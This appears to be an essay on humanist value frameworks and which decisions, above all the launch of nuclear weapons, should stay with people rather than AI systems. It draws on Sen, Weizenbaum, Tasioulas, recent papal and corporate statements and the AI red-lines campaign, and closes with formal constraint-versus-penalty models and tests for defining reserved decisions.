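# Humanist values and the decisions AI systems should not control

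## Terms: human agency, flourishing and decisive control

The decision to use nuclear weapons is the standard example of a choice that people should not hand over to artificial intelligence (AI). In the United States the decision belongs to the president, who might have to make it within minutes, relying on warnings that machines have collected and sorted. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an intercontinental missile spends at most half an hour in the air. People who are frightened and short of time often decide badly, and AI systems now outperform people at a growing number of tasks. Why should a person make this decision rather than the best available system?

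Arguments for human control that rest on the faults of today's AI systems will no longer hold if those systems improve. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, expects AI to match or exceed human performance in more and more national security work, but still concludes that launching nuclear weapons must remain "a distinctly human responsibility". Part of his reason is that machines cannot replicate moral judgement or common sense, which is also a claim about performance. A humanist value framework, by contrast, is a set of principles for judging technology by its effects on human agency and flourishing, which it ranks above other aims. Its defenders conclude that there should be reserved decisions, which a rule keeps for people even where an AI system could make them.

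The word "humanism" first described Renaissance scholars who drew on Greek and Roman learning. It now usually means a philosophy that starts moral inquiry from human beings and their potential. Secular humanists ground ethics in reason and reject religious authority. Humanists International's *Declaration of Modern Humanism* (2022), the creed of the movement's global body, traces morality to the ability of living things to suffer and flourish and holds that it needs "no source outside of humanity". Religious humanism includes both congregations that keep the form of worship without the supernatural and traditions, such as Christian humanism, that join humanist principles to a faith. A value framework can be humanist without settling where human worth comes from, but it needs an account of agency and of flourishing.

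### Agency and flourishing

Agency is the capacity of people, alone or together, to make choices that shape what happens to them. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen did much to separate it from well-being. *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, treated the two as different perspectives on a person, "neither of which can subsume the other". The philosopher Lori Keleher explains in *Sen and Nussbaum* (2014), a study of Sen's concepts, that a person's goals as an agent are whatever she has chosen on reflection to pursue, and that they may do nothing for her own welfare. Those goals might include protecting the environment or seeing her enemies ruined.

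A person can have agency even when others act for her. Keleher points out that having to choose the van and the route for each letter she posts would leave her with less freedom of the kind she values. Sen calls what the postal customer has "effective freedom". Other people operate the controls, but they bring about what she wants, in line with what she would have chosen, and because she would have chosen it. An executor who carries out a dead man's will meets these conditions, but a friend who bakes the cake somebody was hoping for, only because he picked up the wrong packet of mix, does not. If armed supporters of a candidate force a woman to vote for the person she already meant to vote for, they violate her agency even though she gets the outcome she wanted.

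These conditions allow a great deal of delegation, to machines as well as to people. An AI system that acts on someone's instructions, toward goals she has set, can extend her agency much as the post office does. Anyone who wants to reserve a decision for people therefore has to explain why effective freedom is not enough in that case.

Flourishing means living well, which includes activity, relationships and understanding as well as pleasure or satisfied wishes. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, treats it as the extent to which every part of a person's life is going well, along with her community and surroundings. Sen's capability approach judges how good a life is by what the person is really able to be and do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example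 of two people who are equally undernourished, one because he is fasting and the other because he is starving. Only the first could have eaten, and an evaluation that leaves this out misses an important difference between their lives.

Agency and flourishing usually rise together, but they can conflict. Suppose an AI system chooses a woman's job, diet, flat and (through planned introductions) friends, and she cannot overrule it. Ten years later she is healthier and richer than she would have been on her own, and she says she is happy. She would score well on the index that VanderWeele and colleagues use, which has two questions on each of six areas: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. None of the twelve questions is about who made the choices in her life, so she would count as flourishing on this index even though she has almost no agency left.

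One reply is that running one's own life is part of flourishing, so she is not doing well. This may be right, but the conflict remains within the concept of flourishing, since somebody still has to weigh health against self-direction. Her contentment does not settle the matter either. Sen's work on what he called adaptive preferences, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, deals with people who come to terms with hardship because they cannot expect anything else.

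Consent makes a large difference. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at universities and AI companies for AI that actively promotes flourishing, concedes that such systems could become paternalistic. It distinguishes "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own longer-term goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. If the woman had asked for help with her own aims and kept the power to dismiss the system, the same job and diet would have been compatible with her agency.

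### From advice to decisive control

Whether a system helps people decide or decides for them is a matter of degree. One useful question is what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the system does | If no person acts | The person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Supplies facts or estimates | Nothing happens | In the loop |
| Recommending | Ranks the options or proposes one | Nothing happens | In the loop |
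| Acting unless stopped | Starts the action, which a person can halt | The action goes ahead | On the loop |
| Deciding | Settles the matter and acts | The action goes ahead | Out of the loop |

The phrases in the last column come from debates about autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, in 2012 the US Department of Defense defined a person as in the loop when the weapon requires a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person on the loop supervises and can stop an automated action, but the weapon can choose and attack targets without that person's input. A person out of the loop has no part. The Arms Control Association adds that there are no agreed definitions of how AI tools might be used in nuclear operations, although most nuclear-armed states have promised some form of human control.

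Decisive control is the power to settle an outcome without anyone else's consent. A system that only advises lacks it, however good the advice. A system that acts under human supervision is harder to classify, because it depends on whether the supervisor can really stop the action. A supervisor with an hour and a clear view of the problem can, but if the same supervisor has four seconds and a screen full of codes, the system has decisive control in practice. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that US Air Force and Space Force officers have said humans will always need to be "in or at least on the loop" of nuclear command. The words "at least" allow for a system that needs no one's permission to proceed.

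A person in the loop has little real control if they approve whatever appears on the screen. The more demanding term "meaningful human control" therefore requires that the person has the knowledge, time and authority to change the outcome, and that others can hold them responsible for it.

### Goals and constraints

A value can enter a decision as a goal or as a constraint. People trade goals against one another. For example, a surgeon may accept a longer operation to leave a smaller scar. A constraint is a condition that every permitted option must meet. The patient's consent is a constraint because the surgeon may not operate without it, however good the expected result.

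The difference between treating human authorisation as a goal and as a constraint matters a great deal for nuclear weapons. A military planner who treats it as a goal, even a very important one, might still choose a system that launches on its own but raises far fewer false alarms, if the gain in accuracy outweighs the loss of the human role. A planner who treats it as a constraint rules that system out before comparing any options. The constraint changes the decision only when the planner would otherwise have chosen the excluded option, so anyone who defends it has to be willing to give up that option's advantages.

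Humanists use both forms, constraints and goals. The first principle of Humanists International's *Luxembourg Declaration on artificial intelligence and human values* (2025) is a constraint: "Decisions that deeply affect people's lives must always remain in human hands." The tenth is a goal, to use AI for human happiness and to maximise human freedom. Neither form can replace the other. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that, in AI safety, steering a system away from forbidden regions leaves a wide range of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". Similarly, a rule that a person must authorise every launch still permits unreliable sensors, exhausted officers and a reckless president.

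### A nuclear decision in four steps

Shanahan describes nuclear use as the end of a long process that runs through many connected systems, though popular accounts reduce it to one dramatic moment. The systems that carry warnings, advice and orders about nuclear weapons are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) reports that, by some estimates, the American version has more than 200 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. A launch passes through four steps: warning, assessment, decision and execution. Military staff draw up the plans for using the weapons long before these steps begin, so AI that helps with planning could affect which options a president sees.

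Warning is the detection of a possible attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how US satellites and radars already do this with semi-automated technology. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. AI could also compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or identify readings that suggest a broken sensor. Detecting broken sensors could be valuable because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

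Assessment is working out what the warning means. A real launch may not be an attack, and Agahi argues that judging whether it is one takes an understanding of the political and military situation that AI systems may lack. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit nevertheless plans technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. This technology would only give advice, the lowest level of delegation, but the people receiving the advice may be unable to check it. Shanahan worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and about leaders who do not know that AI helped produce the information they are given. Participants in a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2025) were more concerned about outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs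 that people can validate without time pressure.

At the third step, the president consults advisers and chooses. Leaders may have days or weeks, but Shanahan notes that they may have only minutes under launch-on-warning, which means firing back after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. AI could set out the options or recommend one. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would improve the command's decision-making but must never make the decisions, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. That limit would allow recommendations but rule out automated retaliatory launch, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative lists among the possible uses of AI in NC3. But a system that only informs or advises leaders can still contribute to a nuclear war. Slovic and Lin (2026),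 in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation.

Execution turns the president's choice into a launch. The president gives a verbal order rather than pressing a button, and the order passes down through a hierarchy of human officers, as Breaking Defense reported. AI could help the order arrive quickly and securely, a use that the officers quoted by The War Zone favour, and the president would still make the choice. Replacing the officers with AI would be a much bigger change, since several people now have to act before a weapon is launched. A pledge that covers only the president's choice would not rule out replacing them.

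Accounts conflict on how far AI has already entered these steps. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3. Yet the Federation of American Scientists had reported that summer that AI was already in parts of these systems, mainly early warning and signals processing. A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* described integration as under way. Some of the disagreement is probably about what counts as "AI". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) traces automation and AI in nuclear operations back decades and treats modern machine learning as the new element.

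### The positions and what divides them

Humanists hold that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, even if an AI system would decide better. A second view gives control to whoever decides better, person or machine. A third view, from deterrence theory, is that automating nuclear retaliation could make nuclear threats more effective. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) examines this view. Other critics doubt that human control is the right standard, because a person can have control and still use it terribly.

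These camps disagree about whether people or AI systems would make better nuclear decisions. They also disagree about whether the person concerned really has control when a government promises human control, and about how anyone could choose the values behind such a rule when there is no agreed procedure for choosing them.

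## The humanist case for reserving some decisions to people

An argument for reserving some decisions to people can hold up as AI improves only if it rests on something other than AI's mistakes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published an early argument of this kind in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*.

### Weizenbaum on tasks computers should not have

Weizenbaum, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA in the 1960s. The program imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum was startled when people became emotionally involved with it, according to *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023). He came to think that the limits that mattered for computers were moral. In a passage quoted at length in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions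 and psychiatric judgments, but says that people ought not to give them such tasks. Even a computer's correct decisions, he writes, would rest "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is wrong to cause anyone to treat people as less than whole persons.
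2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot describe some parts of human experience.
3. So it is wrong to have computers do work that requires understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the first premise was harder to apply than Weizenbaum supposed. Elections, for example, are better because they deliberately treat voters as anonymous. He also disliked Weizenbaum's suggestion that some refusals need no stated reason, because the public cannot judge a decision that scientists will not explain.

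The second premise is a claim about what machines cannot do, so progress in AI could undermine it. Weizenbaum's own position was less vulnerable to such progress. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had read him as saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he saw no way to set an upper bound on the intelligence a computer might reach. He argued that a computer learns about the world differently from people, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours across a certain range of human affairs.

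In the passage that Berry quotes, Weizenbaum also makes the weaker claim that people should not yet give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise. That reason would no longer apply once somebody built a wise machine. His objection to unacceptable bases for decisions still would, but it is hard to say what is wrong with the basis of a decision that is reliably correct. A judge who convicts a guilty man because of his horoscope has decided on an unacceptable basis, but horoscopes are also unreliable. If they were reliable, Weizenbaum would need a further objection.

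McCarthy could see no good reason to oppose psychotherapy by machine if it cured patients. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but harms patients, and he feared that people treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. This objection would apply even if the machine were good at therapy, but it depends on a prediction about patients that Weizenbaum supported only by analogy with surgeons, many of whom he thought had come to see everybody, including themselves, as objects.

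### Values, procedures and participation

The philosopher John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, offers a more systematic version in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022). He argues against the view that the right action is the one that best satisfies human preferences overall. He finds this view in *Human Compatible*, a book by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and suspects that it is close to the default among leading figures in AI. He objects that, on this view, it would be right to feed a few Christians to the lions if enough Roman spectators wanted to watch. He also objects that preferences can come from prejudice, false information or adjustment to oppression.

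Tasioulas's alternative has three elements. The first is pluralism, the view that a good life includes friendship, achievement, understanding and play, that morality includes justice, charity and the common good, and that no single value underlies them all. The second is that procedures matter as well as outcomes. The third is participation. If a government put a happiness drug in the water supply, people would feel wonderful, but Tasioulas thinks they would lack most of what makes a life go well, which is successful engagement in worthwhile activities.

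He illustrates the point about procedures by comparing cancer diagnosis with criminal sentencing. A patient wants the most accurate diagnosis and has little reason to care whether a doctor or a program produced it. Sentencing seems different to him because he thinks something important would be missing even if a robot judge were less biased and more consistent than a human one. He presents this as an intuition, and a defendant who expects a harsher sentence because of his skin colour may not share it.

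Cancer diagnosis can be a matter of life and death, yet Tasioulas would still leave it to whoever is most accurate. So the gravity of a nuclear launch cannot, at least by itself, be the reason to reserve that decision for people. Humanists need a further reason, and they have at least four candidates, which they often fail to distinguish.

### Choosing among acceptable answers

Values are incommensurable when they have no common scale, so one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. Suppose a woman cannot decide between teaching and journalism, and then the school offers her slightly more money. If the two careers had been equal, the extra money would settle the matter, but often she is as torn as before. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this relation between options parity. In the workshop draft *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) proposes a design for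 AI systems that brings in a person at these hard choices, so that the system can follow human values as they develop.

The humanist argument starts from choices that have no single correct answer, such as the choice of a career. Somebody who chooses teaching is partly settling what sort of person she will be. If a machine chooses for her, she loses that and does not get a more correct answer in exchange. Even a perfect AI system could only tell her which careers to rule out. Weizenbaum made a similar point when he distinguished deciding from choosing. In Just Tech's summary of his *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that can be programmed, while choosing comes from judgment and can take in things like emotion.

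This argument therefore holds however good AI becomes. It also weakens part of the case for automating public decisions. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend algorithms to reduce unwanted variation between human judges. Tasioulas objects that they treat a bail decision as a forecast of whether the accused will abscond or reoffend, and leave out the seriousness of the charge and what detention would do to the accused's family. If judges consider those things too, two of them could disagree without either being wrong. He admits that the public also has an interest in consistency, and has no formula for weighing that interest against allowing such disagreement.

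But the argument reserves very little to people. It covers only the final choice among the options left after someone has removed the bad ones, and the woman could still leave that choice to a friend or a coin without wronging anybody. The argument gives her a right to choose but doesn't require her to use it.

The argument gives almost no reason to reserve the decision to launch nuclear weapons to people. If launching is clearly better or clearly worse than holding fire, there is a correct answer and the argument does not apply. If the options are on a par, perhaps because retaliation would stop further attacks but kill people who had no say in the first one, the choice would express the president's character. That is a terrible reason to let one person decide whether millions of strangers live, even though it is a good reason to let people choose their own careers. A country could debate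 in advance what it is willing to do in its own defence, and that debate might express something worth protecting, but protecting it on those grounds is an appeal to self-government, which is a different argument.

### Someone who can answer for the decision

In 1972 Weizenbaum wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for a machine's output, and that people would therefore have no basis on which to challenge it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the problem its usual name, the responsibility gap, in 2004. On his account, people are responsible for what a machine does only as far as they can predict and control it. Neither the makers nor the operators of a system that keeps learning can predict what it will do later, so for some of its actions nobody meets the conditions for blame.

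The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a war can be just only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills, neither the programmer nor the officer who sent it out chose the target, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

Even an AI system that is almost always right could leave nobody to answer for its mistakes. People could partly solve this by accepting responsibility in advance, as many legal systems require of anyone who keeps a dangerous animal. A minister who installs the system would then answer for whatever it does, but she could explain only why she installed it. If one of its decisions led to a man's death, she could not tell his widow why the system made that decision.

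Buchanan suggested another remedy. He wrote that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains willing to override them, and that a program becomes less dangerous if it can show its reasoning. This is sensible, but a manager who does all of it is still making the decision, with good advice from the program. Tasioulas doubts that showing the reasoning would always be enough, because a sentencing algorithm might be fully transparent and still reason so differently from people that the defendant could not recognise its output as reasons for imprisoning him.

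The president orders a nuclear launch and is clearly responsible for it, but it is much harder to say to whom the president would answer. After a large nuclear exchange there might be no functioning court or electorate, and the victims abroad never had a forum in which to hold the president to account, so accountability after the fact disappears in the gravest cases. Responsibility could still have an effect beforehand, because a person who knows that the deaths will be on their conscience may hesitate. But that is a claim about how leaders behave, and the concept of responsibility cannot establish it. The argument from accountability fits a limited strike better, such as a single weapon used against a warship, because the institutions that could demand an explanation would probably survive.

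### Judgment by a fellow human

Another argument concerns what we owe to the person a decision affects. Tasioulas appeals to reciprocity among citizens, which he regards as central to the rule of law. A human judge lives under the same law as the defendant and could one day be a defendant too, whereas a machine does not share in human solidarity.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) makes a similar argument about killing in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about AI. He says that moral judgment involves "conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person", in response to the idea that machines might tell right from wrong more consistently than people do. He therefore concludes that nobody may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) likewise says in its commentary that judgments over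 life and death must remain tied to the consciences of living people.

Tasioulas grants from the start that the robot judge might be fairer, so greater accuracy would not undermine this argument. The argument does depend on machines lacking conscience and fellow feeling, and a humanist who thought a future system might have them would need to say whether the objection was to machines as such. Also, a defendant who is owed a human judge can presumably choose the machine instead, and he might have good reason to if human judges have a record of treating people like him badly. If he can waive the entitlement, he has a right to human judgment, but the decision is not reserved to people.

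This argument fits a nuclear launch poorly. The president does not hear the people in the target city or consider what any of them has done, and they do not live under the same law as the president. They could fairly complain that nobody had recognised them as persons, whether the order came from a president or a computer. A more modest point still holds, which is that a human being who understands what the order means can refuse to give it or carry it out.

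Leo writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable. He rejects the belief that security requires nuclear deterrence, and he calls the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons an important step. His rule forbids a machine to launch nuclear weapons, but he does not suggest that a launch becomes acceptable when a person orders it.

### Self-government

People value democracy partly for its results. Tasioulas adds that taking part in collective decisions affirms people's standing as free and equal members of a community. An AI system that ran defence policy better than any government would make citizens safer, but they would no longer have a part in deciding the question that mattered most. If self-government is valuable in itself, it seems odd to give up control of war while keeping control of something as minor as local parking.

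However, democracies constantly delegate to judges, generals and central bankers, and voters could choose to delegate to a machine too. Tasioulas cites a 2021 poll in which 51 percent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some of their members of parliament with AI. If voters kept the power to dismiss the system at the next election, they would arguably be governing themselves, and they would have what Sen called effective freedom.

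This reply seems right for most policies, because voters can change their minds. It fails for decisions that nobody can reverse, because the vote to take back control would come too late. A nuclear launch differs in this way from a cancer diagnosis, which can be grave but which the patient can usually check by asking for a second opinion.

The argument from participation also counts against the US president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, almost as much as it counts against giving that authority to a machine. Americans elect the president but take no part in the decision to launch, and the president does not need Congress's consent. People in the target country have no vote, nor do those in neighbouring countries who would live with the fallout. The argument favours the president only to the extent that voters chose this person and can remove them before the next crisis. It gives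 much stronger support to a rule that several elected people must agree before a country uses nuclear weapons first, when there is time to consult them.

So the arguments about hard choices and fellow human judgment, which depend least on machine error, do little to justify reserving nuclear decisions for people. The better humanist argument combines answerability with self-government and relies heavily on irreversibility. It reserves the decision for someone whom citizens chose, who will have to justify it to any survivors, and who has enough time to refuse. This requires much more than that a human decide. Anyone who judges only by outcomes will still object that none of this justifies an avoidable war.

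### What "humanist" means in four programmes

Very different people have taken up the word. Humanists International adopted its Luxembourg Declaration in 2025, and Leo's encyclical followed in May 2026. Between the two, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a new research team. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he promises AI with abilities far beyond human level that always works in the service of people. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, calls his outlook techno-humanism. In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to his 2025 book *Superagency*, he argues that people should steer technology toward whatever increases individual and collective agency.

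All of them judge AI by what it does for people, and none regards technology as an enemy. Leo says technology has been part of human history from the beginning. They disagree about which decisions people must keep.

Humanists International has the widest rule, covering every decision that deeply affects people's lives. A literal reading includes the cancer diagnosis that Tasioulas would leave to the most accurate diagnostician. It also includes Suleyman's favourite example of humanist AI, Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO. He reports that it solved 85 percent of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20 percent at best. Humanists International could reply that a diagnosis is a finding and only the choice of treatment is a decision, but its declaration does not draw that distinction. Leo's category of lethal or otherwise irreversible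 decisions is narrower, though it still seems to include amputating a leg. Both rules clearly cover a nuclear launch. Suleyman and Hoffman do not name any decision that people must keep.

Suleyman instead limits the kind of system. He wants AI that mostly works within particular domains, has real restrictions on its autonomy, and stays subordinate to people. *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (2026), a version of his essay that appeared in Business & Finance that March, calls for people to remain "unequivocally in control" and rules out systems that can endlessly improve and adapt their own purposes. But a narrow program could assess missile warnings and launch when they meet fixed criteria. It would work in one domain, its purposes would never change, and its owners could normally switch it off. Leo's principle forbids such a program, but whether Suleyman's principles do depends on whether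 "in control" means control over the system or over each decision.

It is also unclear which people should have control. Humanists International wants democratic accountability at every level and says that no corporation or nation should wield unaccountable power through technology. Suleyman asks who gets to judge whether developers are serving humanity and says he welcomes oversight, but he does not name a judge. Hoffman doubts that experts and regulators can design the future, and he wants billions of people to have AI to use as they like. In an interview with Fortune (2025), he traced fears about killer robots, lost jobs and lost privacy to a common worry about human agency. Wide access to AI makes sense for a tutor or a writing assistant, which each person can choose whether to use, but it does not give citizens a say in a nuclear launch.

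Suleyman and Hoffman use similar language but disagree about speed. Suleyman commits to putting humans first and to faster innovation, "but in that order". Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reports that Suleyman would give up some capability to keep control, and that he called accelerating at all costs a "crazy suicide mission". Hoffman thinks moving quickly protects human agency. He argues that competition between companies and countries makes a worldwide ban close to impossible to organise, and that those who hold back will have less influence on what others build. He therefore favours what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which developers release a technology, watch what happens and correct course. He points out that people once predicted disaster from the printing press, the telephone and the car.

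That argument is reasonable for mistakes that people can survive and correct, as they could with the telephone. It does not apply to a nuclear launch, and Hoffman does not say that it does. He mentions nuclear war only as a threat that AI might help reduce. He also says that prohibition *alone* is never enough, which allows for a few prohibitions. Still, reserving a decision to people means prohibiting AI from making it, and a reader who took only Hoffman's general attitude from the book would be slow to adopt such a prohibition.

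Both men have money or careers at stake. Hoffman sits on Microsoft's board, led an early investment round in OpenAI and co-founded the company Inflection AI with Suleyman in 2022. He discloses all this and says he invests because he believes in the benefits. Suleyman's essay ends by inviting readers to apply for jobs on his team. Their arguments may still be sound, but a humanism that reserves no decisions for people is the version that restricts their products least.

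The last disagreement is about why humans come first. Leo gives a religious reason, that God created human beings with a dignity no machine has. Suleyman writes that "humans matter more than AI", but his reasons seem to be partly empirical. *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports Suleyman's view that AI systems are not conscious and that the AI company Anthropic could make AI impossible to control by the way it trains its model Claude. Two months later, he said he would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious (Landymore, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*). Tasioulas accepts that other animals may have a dignity of their own and expects that human-level AI would raise the question again more sharply.

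The case for reserving some decisions to people may not depend on ranking humans above other beings, which some critics regard as bias in favour of our own species. Children matter as much as adults, but no country lets them decide whether to go to war. Similarly, a conscious AI system could have rights without being entitled to launch a missile.

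## Turning the value into a rule for engineers and governments

"People come first" is too vague for an engineer to implement or an inspector to check. Both need to know which decisions the rule covers and what to do when an AI system would make one of those decisions better than a person would.

### Constraints and penalties

Call the set of reserved decisions R. Suppose a planner is choosing between several designs for a command system. Each design *a* has an expected value E[V(a)], the average of its possible results weighted by how likely they are. The planner could consider only those designs in which people make every decision in R, and pick the best of them:

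$$\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}[V(a)] \quad \text{subject to: people make every decision in } R$$

This is the constraint form. In the penalty form, every design competes, but the planner subtracts an amount λ for each reserved decision that the design hands to AI:

$$\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}[V(a)] - \lambda\, n(a)$$

Here n(a) is the number of decisions in R over which an AI system has decisive control. Suppose there is one reserved decision, and the expected value is 1,000 if a person makes it and 1,150 if the AI system does. A penalty of 100 lowers the value of the AI design to 1,050, which is still above 1,000, so the planner transfers control. The constraint excludes the AI design before the planner compares expected values.

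| Advantage of the AI system | With a penalty of 100 | With the constraint | Value the constraint gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Person decides (1,000 against 980) | Person decides | 80 |
| 150 | AI decides (1,050 against 1,000) | Person decides | 150 |
| 10,000 | AI decides (10,900 against 1,000) | Person decides | 10,000 |

A bigger penalty only postpones the transfer. If AI systems keep improving, their advantage will eventually exceed any fixed penalty λ, so a government that adopts one has agreed to hand over the decision at an unknown future date. That may be a reasonable policy, but it does not permanently reserve the decision for humans.

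The penalty form also depends on an estimate of the system's advantage, which may come from the contractor selling it. If the true advantage is 60 and the contractor overstates it by 50, the planner transfers a decision that should have stayed with a person. The same exaggeration makes no difference under the constraint. Estimates for nuclear decisions would be especially poor because there is no long record of nuclear crises to test a system on. So even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to prefer the constraint, at least while the estimates are this poor.

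An infinite penalty would not do the same job, because every real design carries some chance that the AI system ends up deciding, through a software fault or an operator who approves whatever appears. Every design would therefore score minus infinity, and the planner could not choose between them. The constraint has a similar problem, because no design satisfies it with certainty. An engineer would have to restate it as a limit on failure, such as a chance below one in a million per year that a weapon launches without a valid human order. The planner still may not relax that limit to gain accuracy.

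### The cost of an absolute constraint

The last row of the table contains the obvious objection. The constraint forbids handing the launch decision to an AI system even if doing so would prevent an accidental war that would otherwise kill 50 million people. This is hard to defend as a way of protecting human agency, because the people killed would lose all of theirs.

One reply is to let the constraint hold until the gain from breaking it passes some very high threshold. Many people think about duties this way. They believe a doctor should keep a patient's secrets, but not if silence would let an epidemic spread. But in the example above, a threshold of 100 produces exactly the same choices as a penalty of 100. A threshold is in effect a large penalty with a different justification. The constraint would also give way where humanists most want it to hold, because the claimed gain from preventing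 a nuclear war would pass almost any threshold. A government could add conditions, such as a vote in the legislature and evidence from people with no stake in the answer, which would probably protect human control better than the threshold itself.

Another reply is to keep R small and leave the steps around each reserved decision open to AI, which gives the planner more permitted designs to choose from. In the example, an unaided person achieved 1,000 and the AI system 1,150. If a person advised by the system would achieve 1,120, the constraint lowers the result by 30, not 150. Advice may help less than this, since people can ignore good advice and accept bad advice. Still, the fair comparison is between the AI system and the best design that leaves the decision with a person.

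Keeping R small is the better reply, because it reduces the harm the constraint causes without giving up the constraint, though it does not eliminate that harm. If advice could not close the gap, a defender of the constraint would have to say openly that keeping humans in control justifies some avoidable deaths.

### Drawing R as a list

The simplest way to define R is to list what belongs in it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that two non-profit organisations launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asks governments to agree on such a list by the end of 2026. It defines red lines as prohibitions that hold under any circumstances, which is the constraint form. One example is a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority or critical command-and-control decisions to AI systems.

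More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably made it easier to sign, but it also means the signatures are not evidence of support for the nuclear example.

Most of the campaign's examples would not belong in R anyway. Nuclear launch and lethal autonomous weapons concern who decides, but bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, or on chatbots that pretend to be human, forbid the act itself, whoever decides. The proposed ban on self-replicating AI is a mixed case because it applies only where no person has explicitly authorised the copying.

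The list separates rules for governments from rules for engineers. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains the difference. A red line on *uses* binds whoever deploys a system. A red line on *behaviours* binds the developer, who must build the system so that it will not cross the line even when told to. For nuclear weapons, the use rule forbids governments from giving an AI system launch authority, and the behaviour rule requires engineers to make the software incapable of issuing a valid launch order. A frightened government could abandon the use rule quickly, but removing a technical barrier would take longer and involve more people.

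The article also argues that a red line must be precise enough to test. It proposes describing what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then working through cases to narrow the grey area between them. This is difficult for a ban on "power-seeking", because a system that asks for more computing power may just be doing its job, and easier for a ban on self-replication.

Launch authority should be even easier to turn into a rule, because a valid order either came from a person or did not. The other half of the campaign's example, "critical command-and-control decisions", is much vaguer and could cover software that filters out false radar tracks.

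Once governments have defined a line, the article would require developers to prove in advance that their systems will not cross it. It concedes that developers of systems built on large language models probably cannot do this yet. Attackers search for inputs that make such systems misbehave, so a low average error rate is weak evidence that a system will not cross the line. For nuclear weapons, this favours a design in which the model has no connection through which it could send an order, so safety does not depend on the model behaving well.

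### Drawing R with a test

A list is easy to read and to enforce, but it does not help with a decision that its writers never considered. For that, people need a test. The reasons for human control suggest six questions:

- Can anyone undo the result?
- How many people could a mistake harm?
- Do people disagree about the values at stake, or only about the facts?
- Does a person need to answer for the decision to those who bear its effects?
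- Does a person have time to deliberate?
- Could people later take the decision back from the system?

The last question differs from the one about undoing the result, because a hospital can stop using a diagnostic program but cannot bring back a patient who died because the program missed a tumour. The question about scale should cover all of the system's decisions, since a flaw in a sentencing program could harm defendants in every courtroom that uses it, while a biased judge harms those in one courtroom.

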